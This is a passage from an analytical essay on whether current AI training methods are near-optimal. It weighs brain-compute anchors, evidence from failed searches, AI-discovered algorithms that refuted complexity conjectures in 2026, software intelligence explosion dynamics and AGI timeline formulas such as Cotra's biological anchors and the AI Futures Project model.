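| Cat brain | 2 × 10^21 | Hunt and play |
| Raven brain | 2 × 10^22 | Use tools and plan |
| VPT (2022) | 5 × 10^22 | Play Minecraft |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10^24 | Human language |
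| Whole human brain | 10^25 | General intelligence |

He thinks the human brain has no special design. It looks like an ordinary primate brain that has grown larger and trains for longer, and too few genetic changes separate us from our recent ancestors for evolution to have invented a new architecture. Language then let people learn from everyone before them. He also cites brain scans suggesting that the brain's language areas learn by predicting words and represent them much as language models do. He expected AI to match human intelligence between 2026 and 2032, and gave AGI a 75% chance by 2032.

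If he is right, evolution and AI researchers have found similarly efficient methods, which would support both near-optimality and sufficiency, although he allowed that some new algorithms might be necessary. But his evidence is too coarse to establish near-optimality within a factor of 10. His estimates for brains are uncertain by about that much, and nobody can precisely compare the intelligence of a program that plays Minecraft with that of a raven. Grok 4's training run also used 50 times his figure for the human brain. Compute alone has turned out to be a weaker guide than the table suggests, though this doesn't refute his forecast.

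Even if neural networks match the human brain, the brain itself may not be near-optimal. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that bird brains do more with less space and energy than primate brains. Evolution has therefore found at least one more efficient design, which our ancestors did not inherit.

### The case for a much more efficient method

In a 2021 essay, Byrnes assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning, and that researchers will eventually understand it. On those assumptions, he gives at least a 25% chance that training an AGI from scratch would cost less than $10 million.

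Ajeya Cotra's forecast multiplied the 10^24 figure by about 1,000, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its biological counterparts. Byrnes objects that this counts the same inefficiency twice. A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP per second might draw 200 kilowatts, while a brain needs about 20 watts. The cost of running the calculation on real chips already includes that 10,000-fold difference in efficiency. He thinks the right factor is well below 1, once engineers have had a few years to improve the first versions.

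More recently, Byrnes guessed that a single gaming graphics card could train an AGI. Such a card can perform about 10^14 FLOP per second, so the 10^24 FLOP needed to simulate the brain would take it over 300 years. To finish within a year, the training method would have to use about 300 times less compute than simulating the brain, and 160,000 times less than Grok 4's training run.

Attempts to learn from the brain have so far provided little evidence for such a large saving. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, but Branwen observes that none has clearly beaten backpropagation. According to the reply to the data argument, such rules also have to cope with slow, noisy cells, which a chip doesn't have. Byrnes's case rests more on what current systems can't do, such as learn continually from experience, and on how little the circuits of the cortex resemble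 a Transformer. Those differences are real, but we can't infer from them how much compute a system without these shortcomings would need.

If someone finds a method like the brain's, Byrnes expects it to spread quickly. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet to GPT-2, and much of that time went into building software, chips and a trained workforce. A new method could reuse most of these, so he estimates three to six years from the first rough code to training at industrial scale.

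## What failed searches show, and what automated research might find

Researchers have spent years looking for training methods far better than the current ones and have found only a few large improvements. This may be evidence that few exist. Its strength depends on where people looked and on whether their experiments would have revealed a much better method if they had tried one.

### Weighing a failed search

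Let p be the prior probability that a method with a compute multiplier above 10 is out there to be found. Let d be the probability that the search so far would have found it if so. Once the search has failed, Bayes' rule gives

P(it exists | the search failed) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 50% and d is 90%, the probability falls to 9%. If d is only 10%, it falls to 47%, so the forecaster has learned almost nothing.

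Roughly, d is the share of plausible methods that researchers have tried, multiplied by the chance that their tests would reveal a good one. Here are three invented searches, all starting from 50%:

| Search | Share of methods tried | Chance that a test reveals a good one | d | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, with large tests | 80% | 90% | 72% | 22% |
| Wide, with small tests | 80% | 20% | 16% | 46% |
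| Narrow, with large tests | 10% | 90% | 9% | 48% |

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so further failures matter only if they involve new ideas or come from better tests. Most published tests that found little or no gain belong in the second row because they used models far smaller than the leading ones.

A failed search is stronger evidence against there being many large improvements than against there being just one. Suppose there are either five undiscovered improvements or none, with equal probability, and a search has an independent 16% chance of finding each. If all five exist, the search would miss them all 42% of the time, so a failure lowers the probability that they exist from 50% to 29%. If the choice were between one improvement and none, the probability would fall only to 46%.

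### Christiano's graduate students

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2018 thought experiment by Paul Christiano, in which graduate students from 1990 are given a big budget and all of 2017's hardware, data and other technology except AI. He thought 20 good students could plausibly get close to the best results of 2017 in supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and reinforcement learning within three years. That would replace 27 years of research with 60 person-years of work. If true, his claim suggests that searches in machine learning are usually thorough.

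He thought they would more likely than not succeed if they could also ask one yes-or-no question a month, such as whether to explore some approach. He was less sure about students from the 1970s, because backpropagation didn't become prominent until the 1980s. Part of his evidence was that he had independently come up with two well-known algorithms while writing about AI safety, including the one behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero. This suggested to him that such ideas aren't very hard to find.

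If 60 person-years are enough to rediscover most of what matters, researchers should already have found most of the easy improvements to Transformers, on which they have spent far more time. But nobody can run Christiano's experiment, and the closest substitutes support different conclusions. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt an image-recognition network from 1989 with modern techniques and cut its error rate by 60%. That is a modest improvement for 33 years of ideas, and it fits the view that most progress came from hardware and data. However, by 2020 researchers could match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute. If the field quickly finds near-optimal methods, such a large improvement shouldn't still have been possible after 2012.

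The Chinchilla correction is also hard to classify. For about two years, well-funded researchers had divided their compute badly between model size and data. Byrnes suggests nobody noticed sooner because the mistake cost little until training runs became huge, and exposing it took many expensive runs. On his account, people fixed the problem soon after it began to matter, which supports Christiano's side. But it also means researchers can miss a mistake until somebody can afford the experiment that reveals it.

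Christiano's claim also has an implication less favourable to near-optimality. If the students of 1990 mainly lacked hardware, good ideas become easy to find when the hardware arrives. The next good ideas may become easy to find only with computers that nobody has built yet, in which case we can learn little about them from today's failed searches.

### What Llama 3 showed in 2024

The forecaster who pointed out in 2024 that nobody had matched Llama 3 405B for about $300,000 was also reasoning from a failed search. He added that if anyone outside the leading companies had a much better method, those companies would already have adopted it. He also cited Mosaic, which specialised in collecting compute multipliers but whose model DBRX had been a failure.

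His opponent agreed that the leading companies were probably at most a factor of 2 ahead of published methods. But he suspected that their researchers had looked only at small changes to what already worked. That might be sensible if scaling will soon produce AI systems that can search much more widely, but it would make d small.

Two years later, Magic matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which probably cost around $400,000, judging by the price of Magic's larger run. V4 Pro is very likely at least as good as Llama 3 405B, since it is much newer. If so, Magic did in 2026 almost exactly what the forecaster had correctly said nobody could do in 2024. The failure to find such a recipe by 2024 was poor evidence that nobody would find one later.

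The forecaster also set aside the reasoning model o1, because nobody knew how much compute its training method saved. Forethought considers reinforcement learning on reasoning probably the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. The forecaster's argument was about matching a model's ability to predict text, so he could not have used it to predict a large gain of another kind.

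### How a search can miss a better method

One reason to stay close to existing methods is that the parts of a training system depend on each other. In an online debate in early 2025, one participant described a new trick that needs the network's internal signals in one format, while an older trick saves time only if they stay in another. An engineer has to drop one trick or find a clever way to combine them. A method that changes everything at once loses all the older tricks, so it can look worse than the current method even if it would eventually be much better.

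Large tests are also expensive, and companies' chips are already in use. A researcher with an unusual idea has to show that it works in a small experiment before anyone will pay for a big one. This filters out ideas that help only at large scale. If nobody had trained large models, researchers might have missed how the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

Forethought argues that such ideas become easier to find as compute grows. Suppose nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026. With that year's compute, even a badly built one might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times, and the advantage would still have been obvious. In a small experiment, where the advantage is only a few-fold, a poorly chosen learning rate could have hidden it. Failures at scales where companies routinely train are therefore better evidence than failures in small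 experiments, but they are weak evidence about scales that nobody has reached.

AI companies publish less about their methods than they used to. They have commercial reasons to keep successful methods secret and little reason to describe failed ones. An outside forecaster who sees few large improvements published can't easily tell whether companies found few, found some and kept them secret, or never looked.

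### Three beliefs that failed in October 2026

Computer scientists have long cited failed searches to support conjectures that known algorithms are the best possible. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) contains notes that Bill Gasarch had written two years earlier about three such conjectures. For each, the first reason he gave for believing it was that many people had worked on the problem without success, which he said was not mathematical evidence but was worth noting. In October 2026, AI systems refuted all three conjectures.

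One of them was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard algorithm takes about n² steps, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's Claude, that takes n^1.9992 steps. Ignoring constant factors, this improvement of n^0.0008 saves less than 2% of the work for a list of a billion numbers, and halves it only for a list of 2^1250 numbers or more. By the definition of near-optimality used here, the old algorithm is within a factor of 1.1 of the new one for any list of up to 10^51 numbers.

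How people missed it is more worrying for anyone who relies on failed searches as evidence. Before Claude's discovery, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, two leading experts, had tried similar approaches based on other algebraic identities, without success. The identity that worked dates from 1981 and the algorithm that Claude modified dates from 1982, so both had been available for more than 40 years.

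The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis looks far more dramatic. It concerns 3-SAT, in which a solver has to decide whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis from 1999 was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI published an algorithm that takes about

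2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, and Anthropic soon released its own refutation. The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work.

But the exponent shrinks extremely slowly as a fraction of n. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent would still be three quarters of n at n = 2^64 and half of n at n = 2^256. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated when Anthropic's version starts to beat the best older algorithms. With his improvements, it needs about 2^420 clauses (conditions) to do so in an easy case with as many clauses as variables, while the observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will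 ever beat the standard method for solving such problems in practice.

Much of the theory built on the hypothesis survives too. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, is still plausible. They show that many conclusions drawn from the refuted hypothesis also follow from the older one, with a slightly smaller exponent. So although the refuted hypothesis is badly wrong as a mathematical statement, its failure makes no practical difference for any problem small enough for a computer to store.

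Experts hadn't all been equally confident. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) has interviews with Ramamohan Paturi, who co-proposed the hypothesis and was surprised, and Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted it for years and felt vindicated.

Matrix multiplication is a better warning for AI forecasters, because it makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The usual method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists how the exponent has fallen, to 2.807 in 1969, 2.376 in 1990 and 2.3712 by August 2026. In October OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 for matrices of complex numbers. That reduction was about 25 times as large as the total over the previous 36 years, so anyone extrapolating from those years would have expected almost no improvement.

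If the new algorithm had no overhead, it would multiply two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices with about a thousandth of the usual number of operations. The formula C ≈ 6ND would then greatly overstate the compute that training needs. Algorithms of this kind usually have overheads too large for practical use, so this is no reason to expect training to need less compute soon. Still, matrix multiplication is another area where nobody has shown that current practice is near-optimal.

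Gasarch's post also discusses using the neatness of a running time's formula as a guide to whether it is optimal. He thinks 2.25 is a plausible final answer, but 2.371 never was. By that standard, n log n steps for multiplying two n-digit binary numbers also looked final. In October, OpenAI reduced this by a factor of log n raised to the power 2^(−82), an exponent so close to zero that the gain is negligible. Other contributors then raised the exponent to 2^(−14.38), which is still far too small to matter.

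These cases are a reason to state any belief in optimality with a factor and a scale, as in "nobody will find a method that is 10 times better at 10^27 FLOP." That claim can be true even if someone eventually finds a better exponent. Breakthroughs also differ in how many other problems they help solve. Claude's algorithm sped up many problems at once because computer scientists had already shown how to convert them into the one it solves. By contrast, Fortnow notes that the new 3-SAT algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because converting that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. An improvement in text prediction might likewise help with every other skill or with hardly any.

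### When software improves itself

Automated researchers could search far more widely than people have. They could also set off a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop that economists' models of research usually describe with a parameter r. This parameter is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

The threshold is r = 1, which takes only a few steps to derive:

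1. By the definition of r, efficiency doubles once when total research grows by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many of them.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last.

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the previous one, so progress slows. The third step is optimistic, because reducing training compute doesn't automatically reduce the compute needed to run the trained model, and twice as many researchers may do less than twice as much useful work.

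In a period when efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, r is roughly the ratio of their growth rates:

r ≈ ln(yearly gain in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development grew 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. Using that as a stand-in for the growth of research effort gives very different values of r, depending on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right:

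| Estimate of progress | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, learning algorithms since 2018 | 1.3 times | 0.4 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6 times | 0.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues' history, with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9 times | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.9 |
| Anson Ho, including better data | 10 times | 3.9 |

These figures are crude because they rest on one company's spending over a single year, while most of the efficiency estimates cover longer periods. Every value of r is too high if research effort grew faster than assumed, and too low if it grew more slowly. But the threshold lies in the middle of the range, so whether to expect the loop to accelerate depends partly on which estimate of past progress is right.

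### Where the loop would stop

Even with r above 1, the loop ends when software reaches its ceiling. Suppose that automated researchers double efficiency in the first three months and that r then stays constant until efficiency has grown by a factor of k. The time to reach the ceiling would be:

| Room left for improvement (k) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 years | 10 months | 7 months |
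| 500 | 125 years | 2.2 years | 10 months |
| 160,000 | 40,000 years | 4.3 years | 10 months |

The factor of 500 is the gap between Grok 4's training run and the lower estimate for a human brain, and 160,000 is the saving that Byrnes's guess about a gaming graphics card would require. With r = 2, the ceiling hardly affects how long the loop lasts, but it determines how much the loop achieves. A tenfold gain equals less than a year and a half of recent growth in training compute, while a 160,000-fold gain equals more than seven years. If current methods are within a factor of 10 of optimal, a software intelligence explosion would be a single jump that developers could also get by buying more chips.

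In practice r would probably fall as software approached its ceiling, so the loop would slow down before then. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* contains a small example of automated research reaching a limit. Within a week of the refutation, Majdoddin, working with Claude models, had cut the crossover point in the easy case from 2^33,858 clauses to 2^420. He also showed that, by his simplified measure of computation, no algorithm of the same general design can help with ordinary 3-SAT problems below about 2^6,000 variables. Going further would take a different kind of algorithm. Automated researchers might similarly run out of ways to improve the Transformer and then depend on finding a new paradigm.

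The loop could stop sooner because some improvements pay off only in much larger runs, which researchers can't do with a fixed number of chips. Forethought calculates that holding compute at 10^18 FLOP lengthens the historical halving time from about 7 months to about 13. Without the switch to the Transformer, it would be far longer. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes this as evidence that progress from software alone is more likely to level off after a modest gain than to sustain itself, at least until companies have far more compute.

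But Forethought also argues that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes new improvements possible, past progress is a poor guide to how many the next increase will allow. Automated researchers with enough chips for runs of 10^32 FLOP might find many methods that nobody could have discovered at 10^27. The loop could then be weak today but become powerful after another decade of building data centers.

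Experiments are the other likely bottleneck. Suppose the chips available for experiments stay fixed, so research effort grows only as the number of researchers raised to the power a. The loop then accelerates only if a × r is above 1. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies r = 1.9. If a = 0.5, the product is 0.95, and progress slows down.

More efficient training would make up for some of this, because researchers could reach the same loss with less compute and so run more experiments. That would help them measure how little compute a model needs to reach a given result, but not find out whether a method improves results at 10^28 FLOP, which may still take a run of about that size.

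The two participants in the 2025 debate disagreed about how serious the bottleneck is. One thought that AI systems might double the productivity of a company's researchers but not increase it tenfold, because progress depends mainly on choosing the right idea and testing it in large runs. The other replied that most of the work is engineering, and that fast engineers can also make experiments cheaper. He estimated that running 50 copies of a then-current model would cost about $400,000 a year if each worked a quarter of the time. At that price, the automated engineers would use little of the compute a company needs for experiments.

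Recent evidence shows that AI is already speeding up research, but it doesn't show whether r is above 1. The speed-ups from AI at Anthropic and OpenAI could be one-time gains from giving AI systems work they have become able to do. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating after AI systems had taken over nearly all the research and the supply of chips had stopped growing.

The algorithms that AI systems discovered in October may also make automated research look easier than it will be in machine learning. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try a huge number of ideas and discard the failures with little compute. But testing whether a new training method works on a large model requires training a large model.

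## Putting the assumption into a timeline forecast

A short formula shows how much near-optimality matters to a forecast. Let G be the gap, meaning how many times more effective compute AGI needs than today's largest training run provides. If training compute grows c-fold a year and better methods make each operation worth a-fold more every year, then after T years effective compute has grown by a factor of (c × a)^T. Setting that equal to G and taking logarithms gives

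T = ln G / (ln c + ln a)

### A worked case

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 1,000-fold and that compute grows fourfold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, AGI arrives in 6.91/(1.39 + 1.10), or 2.8 years. If methods don't improve, the second logarithm is zero and AGI arrives in 5.0 years.

Near-optimality usually means something in between, with some improvement left and then a ceiling. Once methods have gained their last factor of k, compute has to supply the rest:

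T = ln(G/k) / ln c

With a ceiling of 10, compute must grow 100-fold, which takes 3.3 years. Methods hit the ceiling after 2.1 years.

These results depend heavily on compute continuing to grow. Suppose compute grows 64-fold in the first three years, then slows to 1.5-fold growth a year. Without better methods, a 16-fold gap remains at year three and takes another 6.8 years to close. If methods have improved by the ceiling of 10-fold, the remaining gap is only 1.6-fold.

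| Methods | Compute keeps growing 4 times a year | Compute growth falls to 1.5 times a year after year three |
|---|---|---|
| Improve 3 times a year, no ceiling | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Improve 3 times a year, up to 10 times in total | 3.3 years | 4.1 years |
| Don't improve | 5.0 years | 9.8 years |

A ceiling of 10 delays the forecast date by half a year if compute keeps growing and by 1.3 years if its growth slows. If no improvement is left, the delays are 2.2 and 7 years, respectively.

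The ceiling's effect also depends on the size of the gap. At these rates, effective compute grows about 180-fold before methods reach a ceiling of 10, so the ceiling would make no difference to a smaller gap. Somebody who thinks AGI is very close can mostly ignore the question of near-optimality, unless they think methods have almost nothing left to gain. But for a 100,000-fold gap with the same slowdown in compute, the ceiling of 10 moves AGI from 5.7 years away to 15.5.

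### When AGI might need a breakthrough

The calculation so far assumes that current methods will reach AGI with enough compute. Now suppose that methods can improve a lot, but that there is a 50% chance that AGI needs a breakthrough first. Suppose also that the wait for this breakthrough follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 years, so if it hasn't come yet, it has the same chance of coming each year.

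Compute and ordinary methods keep improving during the wait. If AGI needs the breakthrough, it therefore arrives either in 2.8 years or when the breakthrough comes, whichever is later. On average that takes

2.8 + 10 × e^(−0.28) ≈ 10.4 years

Averaging this with the 2.8 years for the other half of the cases gives a mean of about 6.6 years. The median is still 2.8 years. The breakthrough has a 24% chance of coming within that time, so the overall chance that AGI arrives at 2.8 years is 62%.

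If methods are instead within a factor of 10 of optimal and need no breakthrough, AGI takes 3.3 years. That is earlier than the previous scenario's mean of 6.6 years but later than its median of 2.8. If methods have no room left to improve and compute growth slows, AGI takes 9.8 years, which is later than both. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every input and still disagree about whether near-optimality makes AGI earlier or later, because one reports a mean and the other a median.

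The one-half chance of needing a breakthrough is invented, and the answer depends on it. With steady compute growth and a ceiling of 10, near-optimality lowers the mean if that chance is above about 7%, but lowers the median only if it is above about 70%. With slowing compute growth and no improvement left, near-optimality lowers the mean only if the chance is above 92%.

However, the comparison produces an earlier mean date for AGI only because it assumes that near-optimal methods are sufficient and gives improvable methods just an even chance.

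### Counting the same progress twice

The easiest mistake to make with this formula is to take a from a historical study and G from an estimate for current methods, which counts some of the Transformer's gains twice. An estimate that AGI would take 1,000 times today's compute with current methods already assumes how well a Transformer performs at that scale, so the 1,000 accounts for any gain from its steep loss curve. The historical rate of a threefold gain each year also includes some of that gain, as part of the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM.

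In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew roughly as compute to the power 0.4. If compute grows fourfold a year and nobody invents anything, that lead still grows by 4^0.4, or about 1.7-fold a year. A forecaster who counts this growth as algorithmic progress, but measures the 1,000-fold compute gap in Transformer compute, gets 3.6 years instead of the correct 5.0. Measuring everything in LSTM compute would also give 5.0 years, because the gap would then be 1,000^1.4 instead of 1,000.

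The formula should use the rate of improvement over the methods used to define the gap. If that rate is 1.3-fold a year, as Byrnes estimates for learning algorithms since the Transformer, the worked example takes 4.2 years. At 1.6-fold a year, the rate in the NanoGPT speedrun, it takes 3.7 years. New methods whose advantage over the Transformer grows with scale count toward this rate, because the gap doesn't already include them.

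Forethought describes the same problem in a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would soon make the cap too loose. If most of that fall happened only because training runs were growing, the cap would stay effective for longer than the draft assumes.

A forecast that assumes current methods are near-optimal also has to account for better data. The threefold yearly fall in training costs reported in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* includes gains from better data, so a ceiling on architectures and optimizers alone wouldn't stop it.

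### What went wrong with the biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much. Her compute estimate was a weighted average of several others, most of them based on the human brain, and she gave a 10% probability to all of them being far too low. Her median date for TAI was around 2050.

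In February 2026, Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* because most of its assumptions had held up well but its date no longer looked plausible. He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the forecast's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because the amount of compute grew about 3.6-fold and it was used about 3.0 times as efficiently. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly close, but they had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the measured rate was 200%.

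The formula shows how much damage one wrong rate can do. Alexander describes the forecast as having to cross about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant rates that takes:

| Growth rates used | Effective compute grows each year | Years to grow 10^12-fold |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Correcting compute only | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Correcting algorithms only | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Correcting both | 10.7 times | 12 |

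The real models are more complicated, so their dates differ. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model, it predicted AGI in 2030 rather than 2043.

Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress in her forecast, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. Alexander thinks the bigger problem was that AlexNet's level of performance had become easy to reach, and measured progress is much faster on hard targets.

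Cotra's error may instead have come from leaving out better data and new kinds of training. She expressed her gap in terms of 2020 methods, which already included the Transformer, and her 30% a year is almost exactly Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms since then. If he is right, she wasn't far off about learning algorithms. A forecaster who sets *a* close to 1 today because they believe learning algorithms are near-optimal would be leaving out the same sources of progress.

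David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, raised a different objection, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. This is a near-optimality estimate relative to the brain, with a k of about 300. But she based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which have little to do with the state of algorithms in 2020 and would have given about the same figure in 2000 or 2040. If so, the starting point of her forecast wasn't really tied to a date, and it is unclear which algorithmic progress should be subtracted from it. At 3.6-fold growth a year, 2.5 orders of magnitude correspond to four and a half years.

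Alexander also recalls an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made against the forecast. If deep learning were going to take until the 2050s to reach AGI, people would be looking hard for something better all that time and would probably find it. AGI arrives by whichever route is faster. Suppose scaling alone would take 30 years, and the wait for a new paradigm that delivers AGI immediately is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 years. The expected time to AGI is then 10 × (1 − e^(−3)), or 9.5 years. Near-optimality would rule out the new paradigm and make the expected time 30 years, so it delays AGI most when scaling is slow.

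So far no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and Alexander attributes the shorter timelines to deep learning producing results quickly. He also notes that Cotra's model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that one reason for this overconfidence was that the model used single values instead of distributions for important inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

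### How fast compute will grow after 2028

The worked case assumes that compute growth will drop sharply, as Vladimir Nesov argued in a 2025 post, *Slowdown After 2028*. He calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, because companies were spending 2.35 times as much each year and chips were delivering more performance per dollar. At that rate, a system for 2028 would cost about $140 billion, which he thought was just about possible. One for 2030 would cost $770 billion, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

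Once spending levels off, training compute can grow only as computation gets cheaper, which Nesov put at 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase he expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years. Natural text would run out at about the time spending levels off. He estimated that a sparse mixture-of-experts model making the best use of 2028's compute would need 1,400 trillion tokens of training data, far more than exists.

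One commenter thought annual growth of 1.56-fold was more realistic, from 20% better hardware and 30% more chip production. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years instead of 22. Chipmakers could also cut their profit margins, but Nesov calculated that this would be a one-time saving of less than three years. Another commenter expected progress to lag behind compute, because developers take time to learn how to use larger systems. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

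Recent data mostly fit Nesov's account. According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which together explain the fivefold annual growth in training compute. If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year, close to the 1.5 in the worked case. Growth in newly sold computing power has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. The largest known data center has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta expects one with 3.7 million by January 2028, an increase of about 2.2-fold a year. Since a data center of that size takes around two years to build, forecasters can already estimate much of the compute that developers will have in 2028. They know far less about 2030, because compute then will depend on how much money AI has made.

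The formula also treats compute and algorithms as independent, which they probably aren't. Researchers need compute to test ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a standard model of how researchers find new ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger β makes further improvements harder to find, while λ describes how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A gives its growth rate, which stays constant only if A^β and E^λ grow equally fast. So in the long run

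growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves algorithmic progress too. It also halves the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, provided the horizon is a power law in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested that assumption on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, and 95% after a correction for the mix of model size and data. The data cover four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and the largest models fell slightly below the line.

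Under OpenAI's own projection of its spending, compute growth slows around 2028. The forecast date for an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time then moves from 2029 to 2033. For a system that completes them 80% of the time, the date is seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

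The same effect appears with the 100,000-fold gap. If algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute, AGI takes 5.7 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute after year three, its yearly gain falls from 3-fold to about 1.4-fold and AGI takes 8.6 years. A slowdown in compute can therefore look much like a ceiling on methods, and if algorithmic progress falters around 2030, it will be hard to tell which is the cause. Whitfill and colleagues' model also assumes that extra researchers, human or AI, contribute nothing without extra compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. If AI systems can speed up research using existing chips, the model overestimates the delays.

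### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, builds that speed-up into its forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, estimates how much effective compute AI would need to replace all of a company's programmers. It now bases this estimate on an extrapolation of METR's time horizons instead of on the brain. In the model, effective compute depends on training compute and research, and research depends on experiments, coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. As AI systems improve, they take over more of the coding and then the choice of experiments.

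In most of the simulations, most progress towards AGI comes from software, so assuming near-optimality would change this model's forecast a great deal. If software supplies a share s of the growth in log effective compute, removing it multiplies the time to AGI by 1/(1 − s), so the wait more than doubles if s is above one half. The forecasters model diminishing returns with a parameter like β, and accounting for these properly is one reason they moved their date for a superhuman programmer several years later than in their earlier model. In 38% of simulations, better research taste alone would make progress accelerate once AI does all the research. A forecaster who thinks methods are near-optimal would put that number much lower. The model has no separate input for data, but Eli Lifland, one of its developers, expects data bottlenecks would lengthen timelines a bit.

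Kokotajlo's median date for a system that fully automates coding has since moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and then to November 2027 in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August. By then they had also added a simpler method that needs no estimate of effective compute. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

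The August forecasts also show the difference between mean and median. Lifland's median for automated coding was January 2030, but his 90th percentile was October 2070. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030. The last 10% of Lifland's outcomes are at least 40 years after his median, which puts his mean at least two years later than his median, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. If Lifland learned for certain that scaling current methods would work, his mean would move much more than his median.

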